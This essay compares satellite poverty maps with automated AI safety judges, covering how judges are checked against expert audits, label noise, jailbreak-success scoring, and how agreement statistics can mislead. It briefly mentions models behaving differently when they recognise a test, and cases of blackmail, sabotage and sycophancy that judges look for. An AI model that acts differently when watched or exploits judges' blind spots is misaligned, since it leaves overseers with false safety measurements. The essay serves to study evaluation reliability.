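# Checking cheap AI safety evaluators against expert audits: what satellite poverty maps teach

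## Two fields that check a cheap measurement against an expensive one

Satellite poverty mapping estimates how well off the people of a village are from satellite images, usually combined with other digital data. Automated safety evaluation uses a computer program to score what an AI model writes and does, in order to estimate how often the model behaves unsafely. Both fields have a good measurement that is too expensive to use everywhere. Interviewers can visit households, and experts can read a model's outputs closely. Researchers therefore take a cheap measurement of every case, take the expensive one in a few cases, and compare the two in those few.

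The cheap measurement is a *proxy*. The expensive one is the *gold standard*, a flattering name, since surveys and expert verdicts contain errors too.

### How a survey turns a household into a number

Most satellite maps of wealth depend on one family of surveys, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which began in 1984 and were funded mainly by the US government. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* (2025), the programme has carried out more than 400 national surveys in over 90 countries, each typically covering 5,000 to 30,000 households.

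Few of these countries have a list of all their households to sample from, so the surveys sample in two stages, as described in The DHS Program's sampling manual (2012). Staff first sample census districts, with each district's chance of selection proportional to its size. They then list every household in each chosen district, called a cluster, and pick households from the list at regular intervals. The manual recommends 25 to 30 interviews in a rural cluster and 20 to 25 in an urban one. A cluster is roughly a village in the countryside or a neighbourhood in a town, but researchers tend to call both "villages".

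The interviewers ask what the household owns and what the house is like. Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for this in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. Income figures are notoriously unreliable where many people earn no formal wage, and possessions take much less time to record than spending. Their version of the index uses 15 questions, on electricity, telephone, car, motorcycle, refrigerator, television, radio, water supply, cooking fuel, rubbish disposal, toilet, floor, walls, roof and number of rooms.

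A statistical procedure called principal component analysis then boils the answers down to one number. Each answer first becomes a figure. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, for instance, scored floors from 1 to 5 for quality. After putting all the answers on a common scale, the procedure looks for the weights that make the weighted sum

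score = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₖzₖ

differ as much as possible from household to household, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Here z₁ is a household's standardised answer to the first question and a₁ is the weight on that question. Possessions that tend to turn up together, such as a television and a refrigerator, get large weights. A possession that has little to do with the others gets a small one. The analysis yields further sets of weights after this one, but wealth researchers normally keep only the first, which captures the most information; *Approaches and Alternatives to the Wealth Index* traces the practice to a 2001 study by Filmer and Pritchett. The average score of the surveyed households in a village is that village's *wealth index*. It has no unit. Zero is the average household in the data, and a score of 1 lies one standard deviation above it.

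A DHS takes 18 to 20 months, according to The DHS Program's *DHS Methodology*, and interviewers spend about four of those months in the field. In its key facts on household surveys, Development Initiatives reports an estimate that a DHS cost $1.6 million on average in 77 of the countries that receive the most aid. Travel between clusters is a large part of the cost in rural areas, so adding a new village costs more than adding interviews in a village already on the route. Greater precision also raises the cost, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many interviews. In one of the manual's worked examples, a survey needs 846 households per region to estimate a share of about 20% with a relative error of 10%, and 3,382 for a relative error of 5%.

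The surveys therefore reach few households and places. Yeh and colleagues calculated that a given African household appears in a survey of living standards less than once every 1,000 years. When Chi and colleagues made their map, Nigeria's latest Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) had reached 13.8% of the country's wards, its smallest administrative units. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) describes how the DHS programme has continued on a narrower funding base since the US government withdrew in 2025.

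### From an image to a predicted index

Satellites take a cloud-free picture of the same villages about once a week. Yeh and colleagues tested how much of the wealth index they could recover from such pictures, extending 2016 work by Jean and colleagues on five countries. They used the index for 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, based on interviews with about 26 households per village. They matched each village to images of the square around it, 6.72 km on a side. The square has to be wide because the DHS shifts the published coordinates by up to several kilometres to protect privacy. One was a daytime Landsat image with 30-metre pixels and seven bands of light and heat, and another showed the lights at night.

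The researchers trained two neural networks, one on daytime images and one on night lights, to predict the index with as little squared error as possible. They did not program the networks to look for roads or metal roofs. A simple regression then combined the features the networks had extracted into one prediction per village. In the main test, on countries excluded from training, the predictions explained an average of 70% of the variation in village wealth. The finished system mapped all of Nigeria in less than 30 hours of computing.

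Chi and colleagues, whose journal version followed in 2022, worked on a larger scale, with surveys of 1,457,315 households in 66,819 villages across 56 countries. They described each village by 112 numbers, 100 of which came from satellite images processed by a neural network originally trained to predict the hashtags of Instagram photographs. The rest included road density, elevation, rainfall, and Facebook's counts of mobile phone towers and devices. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict a wealth index from these numbers, then ran it on about 19.1 million squares, each 2.4 km across, in all 135 low- and middle-income countries. The model explained 56% to 70% of the variation in wealth, depending on how they separated the test villages from the training villages. The result is only loosely a "satellite map", since models that used satellite data alone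 did worse, and five of the ten most important inputs concerned phones and connectivity.

### What a judge does, and what an audit adds

AI safety researchers want to measure how a language model behaves. An output may be one answer or a long conversation in which the model also operates software, and its written record is called a transcript. Which outputs count as unsafe depends on what the developer wants to rule out, such as deceiving the user or helping with a harmful request. The *failure rate* is the true share of a model's outputs that are unsafe.

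An *automated evaluator*, or *judge*, is a classifier or language model that scores another model's outputs for unsafe behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical one, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as sabotage during a long task. A language model invents scenarios that might bring it out, then plays the user and simulates the software while the model under test responds. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the behaviour was present. The main result for a model is the percentage of its transcripts that score seven or higher, which count as cases of the behaviour.

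Anthropic has used a related tool, Petri, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each model, the company runs 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and has a judge score them on roughly 30 dimensions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety testing, relies on judge scores when it describes the model as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Although the process is called an "automated behavioral audit", it is the cheap measurement in this comparison, not the expert audit.

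In an *expert audit*, qualified people examine a model's outputs or conduct. They can work out whether code matches the model's description of it, or whether a chemical recipe would work, and they can decide that a case fits none of the categories on the judge's form. Bloom's developers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with the judge's. The few large disagreements came from highly technical or jargon-heavy transcripts and from borderline behaviour that people and the judge read differently, which are the cases where a specialist is most useful. An audit can also go beyond transcripts. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on testing by an outside company, Andon Labs, next to the one on automated scores.

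Having experts read every transcript would take too long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At that price, a judge model that reads a 10,000-token transcript and writes a 500-token verdict costs ten cents per transcript, or $1,000 for 10,000 transcripts. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each, the same transcripts take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the next version of the model will probably arrive before the expert has finished. The number of situations worth testing is also a problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports Anthropic's view that the behaviours of current systems go far beyond what researchers can test by hand.

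### The two procedures side by side

| Part of the procedure | Poverty mapping | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Case | village | model output |
| Material for the cheap measurement | satellite image and other digital data | transcript |
| Cheap measurement (*G*) | predicted wealth index | judge's score or flag |
| Expensive measurement (*H*) | wealth index from a survey | verdict from an expert audit |
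| Cases with both (the *calibration sample*) | surveyed villages | audited outputs |
| Result | wealth map | safety score for the model |

The two fields match well, but they differ in three ways. Satellite images don't show the inside of homes, so they miss part of what an interviewer records. A judge usually has the same transcript as the expert, so when it does worse, the reason is usually how well it reads. The expensive labels are also used differently. The wealth model is trained on the surveys, so there would be no map without them, whereas a judge such as Bloom's follows written instructions, and the hand-made labels are used to check it. Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a village looks the same whether or not a satellite is photographing it.

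### Measuring agreement

*H* is the expert's verdict on an output, and *G* is the judge's cheap score. In the simplest case both are yes or no, with *H* = 1 if the expert finds the output unsafe and *G* = 1 if the judge flags it. We can then describe the judge by its *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of safe outputs it does not flag.

For a wealth map, *H* and *G* are the surveyed and the predicted index, and both can take any value. The usual summary is R-squared:

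R² = 1 − (sum of (*H* − *G*)²) / (sum of (*H* − average *H*)²)

The top of the fraction is the map's total squared error, and the bottom is the total squared error from guessing the average for every village. An R² of 0.70 means that the map leaves 30% of the squared error that guessing the average would leave, so the model is said to "explain" 70% of the variation. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.75 for roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, and values from 0.56 to 0.76 in eight recent papers, so the figure has not moved very far since 2020. It also varies a good deal from place to place. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* (Marty and Duhaut, 2024) reports an average of 0.55 over 59 countries, ranging from 0.14 to 0.85.

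Correlation (r) is a looser measure. It ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely *H* and *G* rise and fall together. Papers often report its square, r², which can be higher than the R² in the formula because correlation doesn't change when every prediction is too high by the same amount. Spearman correlation is looser still, because it depends only on how *H* and *G* rank the cases. Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores on the 40 transcripts.

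In an invented example, a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are unsafe, so its failure rate is 2%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. We assume for now that the experts are always right. The judge flags 180 of the 200 unsafe outputs and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 safe outputs, which is 490.

| | Unsafe (*H* = 1) | Safe (*H* = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
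| Flagged (*G* = 1) | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged (*G* = 0) | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 670 outputs, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true failure rate. Only about a quarter of the flags are correct. The correlation between *H* and *G* is 0.48, which may look low for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

In practice the developer never sees this table. It sees only the 670 flags and the experts' verdicts on the outputs they audit. Suppose the experts have time to audit 500 outputs, drawn at random. On average, ten of those will be unsafe, and the judge will have caught nine and missed one. The developer's direct evidence of the judge's sensitivity then comes from about ten cases, and no expert has read the other 9,500 outputs.

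In real projects, each check has to cover at least as many cases. Chi and colleagues mapped about 286 squares for every village with a survey, and 79 of their 135 countries contributed no surveys. The benchmarks that Gupta and colleagues published with Bloom cover four behaviours and 16 models, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each pairing. That makes 19,200 transcripts, or 480 for each one that a person had labelled, and the 40 labelled transcripts were spread over 12 behaviours. Both groups had to assume that the proxy's errors are much the same on unchecked cases as on checked ones. When is that assumption reasonable enough for a check on a few cases to justify trusting the rest?

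## What the surveys and the expert audits measure

Checking a few cases shows how well a proxy matches its gold standard, but how useful that match is depends on the gold standard. A survey may record something other than the poverty a ministry wants to relieve, and an auditor may use a definition of "unsafe" that leaves out the danger a developer worries about. Interviewers and auditors also make mistakes, and a comparison usually counts those mistakes as the proxy's errors.

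### Possessions and spending

Poverty statistics in low-income countries are usually based on consumption, the value of what a household eats, uses and pays for over a period. Most satellite maps predict possessions instead. Yeh and colleagues chose possessions partly because economists consider them a less noisy guide to a household's long-run position, and partly because far more African surveys with published locations record them. In the few countries where they could compare the two, they measured consumption on a logarithmic scale, so that equal percentage differences count equally. Their wealth index explained only half of the variation in consumption (r² = 0.5), even though it came from door-to-door interviews.

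This gap also affects maps. If a map tracks consumption only through possessions, its correlation with consumption is its correlation with the wealth index multiplied by the index's correlation with consumption. A map with an r² of 0.70 against the wealth index would then have a correlation of √0.70 × √0.50 = 0.59 with consumption, which is an r² of only 0.35.

Researchers who predicted both wealth and consumption from the same kind of data predicted wealth more accurately. Jean and colleagues (2016) explained 55% to 75% of the variation in village assets in five African countries, but only 37% to 55% of the variation in consumption in the four countries with consumption data. Steele and colleagues (2017) combined phone records with satellite data in Bangladesh and, according to a later review, achieved an r² of 0.76 for a wealth index and 0.25 for consumption.

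Satellite maps may predict assets better than consumption because a metal roof or a paved road is visible from above, and last month's food spending isn't. But consumption is also hard to record, since people have to remember what they bought, so some of the gap may come from survey errors. The r² doesn't show how much each contributes. That hardly matters to a ministry looking for villages without electricity, because an asset map works well for that either way. But the same map could mislead a ministry sending food after a failed harvest, because a family can keep its metal roof while eating less.

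### How survey errors lower a map's score

Let *T* be a village's true average wealth and *H* the surveyed figure, so that *H* = *T* + error. The *reliability* of the survey is the share of the variance in *H* that comes from real differences between villages:

reliability = variance of *T* / variance of *H*

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. If the survey's errors have nothing to do with the map's prediction *G*, they leave the covariance of *G* and *H* unchanged on average. They do make *H* more spread out, and that pushes the correlation down:

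observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The square root of the survey's reliability is the correlation between the survey and the truth, so even a perfect map could not have a higher correlation with the survey than that.

Suppose that the variance in wealth between households inside a village is twice the variance between the villages' true averages. With 26 randomly chosen households per village, the error variance is 2/26, or 0.077, times the variance of the true averages. The reliability is then 1/1.077 = 0.93, so a map with an observed r² of 0.70 explains 0.70/0.93, or 75%, of the variation in true wealth. If the interviewers had visited only ten households per village, the reliability would be 0.83 and the same map would have an observed r² of 0.63.

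That loss is modest for a map of wealth in one year but much larger for changes over time, because subtracting one survey from another combines the errors of both, and the real changes are small. In Yeh and colleagues' data, the average change was 0.08 standard deviations of the index. Their predictions explained only 15% to 17% of the measured changes in village wealth, and their simulation showed that it would be hard for any model to do better.

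The shifted DHS coordinates are a separate source of error. The programme moves urban clusters by up to 2 km, most rural clusters by up to 5 km, and 1% of rural clusters by up to 10 km. This doesn't make the interviews less accurate, but researchers then match them to a satellite image centred on the wrong spot. The images that Yeh and colleagues used extend 3.36 km from the centre to each side, so a village moved by the full 5 km is outside the image matched to it.

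To test how location errors affect accuracy, Yeh and colleagues shifted the recorded village locations in their training data further. Accuracy fell, but much more slowly when they tested the models on villages without the additional shift. They infer that their models are more accurate than the published scores indicate, because some of the measured error comes from using the wrong locations for the test villages.

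Censuses in eight countries had also recorded assets, which allowed an independent check by district. The survey matched the census only slightly better than the satellite predictions did, so at least some of the map's apparent errors are probably errors in the survey. Because the census also counts possessions, this comparison can't show whether the map finds people who are short of food.

### Compliance and danger

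An audit also needs a defined quantity to measure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Three automated evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A response counted as a successful jailbreak only if it passed the threshold on all three.

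Five members of the red team at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard, labelled 600 responses by hand to validate this system. Red-teamers attack models to find their weaknesses, and these five were not weapons specialists. Their instructions were to look for specific, usable guidance, such as quantities, named compounds or a sequence of steps that isn't obvious. For the most technical requests, the answer had to be specific enough that a specialist could assess its accuracy, but no specialist did so. A detailed recipe that would fail in the laboratory therefore counts as a jailbreak. The checklists don't fix this, because the researchers compiled them from the answers of another model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

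The labels record that the model complied, not whether the content is dangerous. Compliance is a sensible target for comparing safeguards, since a safeguard has already failed once the model gives detailed instructions, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how much an attacker would gain. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess the responses' accuracy or how much they would help an attacker. They point out that jailbroken models used to give noticeably worse answers, and that recent research finds this drop in quality disappearing as models become more capable. If so, compliance is becoming a better proxy for danger, but the evidence for this comes from other experiments, not from these 600 responses.

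Specialists reviewed the more technical half of the requests before the test. Two of them rated whether each request made scientific sense and whether it had a legitimate use. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other fields, since the same procedure may serve a factory or a bomb-maker. For such requests, a specialist's label would be better informed than a red-teamer's but still open to dispute.

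Sometimes the text of a request does not contain enough information for anyone to label it safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* puts each of 450 harmful-looking requests into one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people label each version. An auditor who sees only the request has to guess which context it belongs to.

Safety labels can also depend heavily on how they are derived. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), researchers had two small models answer requests about pictures and derived safety labels in two ways. One used the models' freely written answers. The other used teacher forcing, in which researchers feed a model a prepared text and read off the probabilities it assigns. The researchers had predicted that the two labels would agree on at least 75% of scenes, but the labels agreed on 60% for one model and 44% for the other. Two much stronger models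 acting as judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with each other on 77%.

### How often the labellers are wrong

A second red-teamer labelled 120 of the 600 jailbreak responses. Timm and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The labellers' kappa was 0.80. They had marked 43% of the responses as jailbroken, and two people each marking 43% at random would agree 51% of the time. If the 120 responses had the same mix, a kappa of 0.80 means the labellers agreed on about 90% of them. The automated evaluators agreed with the first labels on 516 of the 600 responses, or 86%, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

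The team then rechecked the 84 disagreements blind and reversed 18 of its own labels, which raised the agreement to the published 89.0%. This procedure can only increase the figure, because nobody rechecked the 516 agreements. If two labellers disagree on 10% of cases and make their mistakes independently, each is wrong on about 5%, or about 30 of the 600. The review found 18 mistakes. If the other 12 are among the agreements, the real figure is slightly lower, at about 87%. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would have shown how large the correction should be.

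On the corrected labels, the evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks. They missed 23.6% of jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. Much of this pattern is probably because a response had to pass three thresholds at once to be flagged, which makes false alarms rare but misses more common.

Labelling mistakes distort the results most where real failures are rare. The 600 responses included 100 chosen at random from GPT-5.5, which has strong safeguards. The labellers at first marked five of these as jailbroken. The evaluators had flagged none of the five, so they appeared to have missed every jailbreak in this sample. On a second look, the reviewers reversed all five labels.

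In the running example, the experts have so far always been right. Suppose instead that they still recognise all 200 unsafe outputs but wrongly call 1% of the 9,800 safe ones unsafe, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

| | Experts always right | Experts wrong on 1% of safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs labelled unsafe | 200 | 298 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 180 | 185 |
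| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 62% |
| Measured failure rate | 2% | 3% |
| Correlation between judge and experts | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The judge is exactly as good as before, but it doesn't flag most of the 98 outputs that the experts got wrong, and each of those now looks like a miss. By the rule from the surveys, the judge's correlation with the experts' labels is its correlation with the truth (0.48) multiplied by the labels' correlation with the truth (0.82), which is 0.39. In an audit of 500 outputs, the developer would see about 15 labels of "unsafe" and couldn't tell which five were mistaken.

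Having two labellers helps only if they work separately. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* excluded one file of human labels because it was identical to another, and keeping both would have shown perfect agreement between them.

### When experts disagree about what is good

The question of whether a response contains instructions for a cyberattack usually has a right answer, even if a labeller misses it. Other verdicts depend more on judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the gold standard. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each proposal.

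At first the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 49% afterwards. But among the revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

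The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other models, several of which came out after Fable 5, did no better than chance.

Could noisy labels explain the low scores? Suppose that there is a consensus view of each pair, and that every researcher matches it with the same probability *a*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both match the consensus or both miss it, so

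agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

An agreement of 77% gives *a* = 0.87. A model that always matched the consensus would score 87% on the test, and one that scores 60% matches the consensus on about 64% of pairs, so noise in the labels accounts for only a little of the shortfall. The original preferences had an agreement of 53%, which gives *a* = 0.62. With those labels, even a model that always matched the consensus would have scored 62%, and the test could not have distinguished it from a mediocre one.

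The filtering limits the test to pairs where someone saw a clear difference, but people who fund research also have to choose between more closely matched proposals. The labels may also have been made too quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The commenter had the same doubt about the models, which used few tokens and had no web search.

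Research judgment can also be measured against targets other than researchers' preferences. Baig and colleagues list tests that use citation counts, where papers get published, or how the experiments turn out. A claim that models have good or bad "research taste" therefore means little unless the target is specified.

### Who is wrong when they disagree

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one of them did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In these cases, about a third of the total, an expert's label may be a mistake, and more time or better writing would help. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would carry over to new settings. Someone is wrong in these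 cases too, but finding out who may require running the experiment. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A judge that sides with one of them has not made an error in the ordinary sense, and a developer who wants a single answer has to decide whose priorities to use.

Some of a judge's mistakes can be found without an expert. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw two proposals, its stated probability of preferring one of them moved by up to 25 percentage points. The order has no bearing on which proposal is better, so the shift was an error. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

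Labels from several people are useful when a judge and an expert disagree and neither is obviously wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three people and two judge models score conversations between customers and automated phone agents. On the safety of irreversible actions in one set of telecom calls, the three people gave average scores between 0.87 and 0.98, while both judges gave less than 0.2. Whichever person serves as the gold standard, either the judges are wrong or they applied the scoring rules differently from all three people.

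The three people disagreed, however, about how many turns an agent needed to recover from an error. In one set of calls, they counted 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns on average. GPT-5's count was about half of the lowest figure and less than a seventh of the highest, so the size of its "error" depends mainly on which person the researchers pick as the standard. Singh and colleagues conclude that the judges are not the only source of the erratic results on this measure. The people need to agree on what counts as a recovery turn before anyone tries to improve the judge's count.

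More labels of the same kind don't help when the experts and the judge make the same mistake. A red-teamer and a language model may both accept a flawed recipe because it is detailed and well written, which raises the agreement rate. A chemist is needed to find the error. Similarly, checking whether a wealth map locates the households that are short of food requires a survey of consumption rather than another count of possessions.

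## What a high agreement score does and does not guarantee

Even when the gold standard is sound and the proxy agrees with it well, the agreement score is an average over every case in the check. It does not guarantee that the proxy is right about the particular villages a ministry has to decide about, or the particular model a developer does. One of the best-fitting wealth maps yet published puts a fifth of the poor neighbourhoods on the wrong side of a poverty line.

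### How much error an R-squared of 0.75 leaves

R² measures a map's errors against the spread of wealth in the data. Africa has very poor villages and fairly rich city districts, so errors can be small compared with that spread and still be large for any one village. With an R² of 0.75, a quarter of the squared error remains, so the typical error is √0.25, or half, of the standard deviation of wealth. The map therefore only halves the range in which a village's wealth probably lies. Halving it again would require an R² of 0.94.

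Pettersson and colleagues calculated these ranges for their map of 38 African countries, the one with an R² of 0.75. They measured wealth on an index from 0, for a household with none of the listed possessions, to 100, for one with all of them. Their model can predict any percentile of a neighbourhood's likely wealth, so they used the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% interval. These intervals were too narrow at first, containing the surveyed value for only 79.5% of the test neighbourhoods. The researchers then widened them by a margin measured on neighbourhoods outside the training data, which raised the figure to 90%.

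Half of the corrected intervals are wider than 28.7 points. Around the average neighbourhood, an interval of that width runs from 18.1 to 46.8. Households at the bottom have basic floors and few durable goods, and households at the top have televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of surveyed neighbourhoods fall inside this interval. Other published maps have similar or larger errors, so Pettersson and colleagues expect those maps' intervals to be about as wide.

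Pettersson and colleagues also tried a poverty line at 20 points, using only the map's single best estimate for each neighbourhood. Of the neighbourhoods that were really below the line, the map placed 20.1% above it. Of those really above the line, it placed 13.3% below. It classified 84.3% of all neighbourhoods correctly, which implies that about 35% were really below the line. Out of 1,000 neighbourhoods, 350 would be eligible for aid and 70 of those would miss out. Another 86 would receive aid by mistake, nearly a quarter of all recipients. The researchers propose sending interviewers wherever the map's interval crosses the line.

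### Comparing only the poor

Fit usually falls when a comparison includes only poor places. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Poor villages differ less from one another than they do from rich towns, but the map's errors don't get smaller to match. If wealth and predictions both follow bell curves, the new r² is

restricted r² = r²*v* / (1 − r² + r²*v*)

where *v* is the variance of wealth among the villages in the comparison, divided by the variance among all villages. For the poorer half of villages *v* is 0.36, and an r² of 0.75 drops to 0.52. For the poorest fifth *v* is 0.22, and r² drops to 0.40. Nothing about the map has changed.

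The early satellite maps had much lower agreement scores among poorer villages than across all villages. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (2016), Jean, Burke and colleagues explained 44% to 59% of the variation in consumption and assets when they pooled their countries. Their reported gains over night lights alone imply an r² for consumption of about 0.34 among villages below three times the international poverty line, then $1.90 a day, and about 0.22 among villages below twice the line. Center for Global Development's *Can We Measure Poverty from Outer Space?* (2016) puts it at about 0.1 close to the line itself.

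The blogger also roughly estimated what such figures mean for a government. He added random errors to Tanzanian survey data until the result fitted the real data as well as the satellite predictions did. With an R² of 0.55, the government would classify about 75% of villages correctly as poor or not poor. With the fit Jean and colleagues had near the poverty line, it would get about 60% right, not much better than tossing a coin.

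Maps have improved since 2016, but Yeh and colleagues still found that much of their model's explanatory power came from separating wealthier villages from poorer ones, and less from separating the poor from the nearly poor. The r² among poor villages can be low even if the map is just as accurate there, because the differences between those villages may be too small relative to the map's errors. A ministry that has to choose among poor villages would still struggle to tell them apart using the map.

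### The best fit and the best decision

Alternatively, researchers can score a map on the decision it will inform. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, did this for 13,985 divisions, the smallest administrative units in Sri Lanka. They used phone records, satellite images and other geographic data to predict an asset index from the 2012 census. Then they imagined a programme that could fund a fixed number of divisions, and counted how many of the truly poorest ones it would select using the map.

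The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the census index. With a budget for the poorest quarter of divisions, the best models found 83% of them. Choosing the divisions that are darkest at night would have found 45%, and choosing at random 25%, so the map was worth having. With a budget for only the 100 poorest, however, the best model found 55%. The harm depends on which divisions were chosen for the other 45 slots. If they are almost as poor, the loss is small, but a count of correct selections doesn't show whether the money went to them or to a comfortable suburb.

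The best model also depended on the budget. Without the phone records, a random forest, which averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, found 44% of the poorest 100 divisions, and a single small tree found 42%. For the poorest 500, the single tree found 60% and the forest 51%. Choosing a model by any single measure of fit would therefore have given the wrong one for one of the budgets. However, Algama and colleagues didn't compare each model's fit with its decisions, so their results don't directly show that a better-fitting map can lead to worse choices.

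A simulation of cash payments shows more directly that fit alone doesn't determine how good the decisions are. Yamin (2025), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, used household surveys from nine African countries to predict each household's consumption from things like housing and education, once with a linear regression and once with XGBoost, a more flexible machine-learning method. Yamin then simulated distributing a fixed budget according to each set of predictions and measured how close households ended up to the poverty line. The linear predictions achieved 14.6% of the improvement possible if everyone's true consumption were known, and the XGBoost predictions achieved 20.7%.

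The rule for turning predictions into payments mattered even more. The usual rule treats every prediction as exact, so most of the money goes to the households with the largest predicted shortfalls, some of which are just large errors. Yamin kept the linear predictions but used a rule that allows for errors. The improvement rose to 24.5% of the maximum, and the same budget reached about 1.8 times as many poor people. R² could not reflect this gain because the predictions were identical.

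The map that agrees best with a survey may not be the most accurate. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) built an artificial census from a large Mexican survey, so they knew the true poverty rate everywhere. They then checked maps the usual way, against estimates from small local samples, and found that this check was wrong about which map was best. The local estimates are too noisy to serve as a standard at that scale. Maps that used only public geographic data did poorly against the true rates, and in simulations, using them to target aid worked no better than traditional methods.

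### How Bloom's developers checked their judge

Automated safety evaluation has similar problems. Bloom is a good example because its developers, Gupta and colleagues, describe their checks in some detail. They first revised the judge model's instructions repeatedly, reading transcripts by hand to find its mistakes. They chose the 40 transcripts to score by hand only after the instructions were final. These transcripts covered 12 behaviours, including blackmail, self-promotion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The developers then had 11 different models judge the same transcripts.

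Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues think these two models did best partly because the team had written the instructions around their mistakes. The 0.86 therefore applies only to Opus 4.1 with those instructions, and a researcher who runs Bloom with a different judge needs to check that judge's agreement separately.

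The developers also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends. This suits Bloom's cut-off of seven, since a harmless transcript falls below it whether it gets a 1 or a 3. But agreement was weaker in the middle, and the result for a borderline transcript depends on whether it gets a 6 or a 7.

The correlation is probably higher because Gupta and colleagues picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which is the reverse of range restriction. Their choice is sensible for testing a judge on every kind of case. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.48 with the experts when 2% of the outputs are unsafe. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its correlation is 0.85 if the developer picks a sample in which half the outputs are unsafe. Both figures are correct, but the lower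 one is closer to what to expect in ordinary use, because most of a well-behaved model's outputs are harmless.

Forty transcripts also leave a good deal of uncertainty. The standard way to put an interval around a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which the error has roughly the same size everywhere:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.86, *z* is 1.29. Its standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3), which is 0.16 for 40 transcripts, so a 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.97 to 1.62. This converts back to a correlation between 0.75 and 0.92. Rank correlations are slightly noisier, which widens the interval to between 0.72 and 0.93. With 400 transcripts, it would be about 0.83 to 0.89. Opus 4.1 was also the best of 11 judges on the same transcripts, so some of its lead may be luck. There were only three or four transcripts per behaviour, far too few to tell whether the judge is good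 at spotting blackmail but bad at spotting sycophancy.

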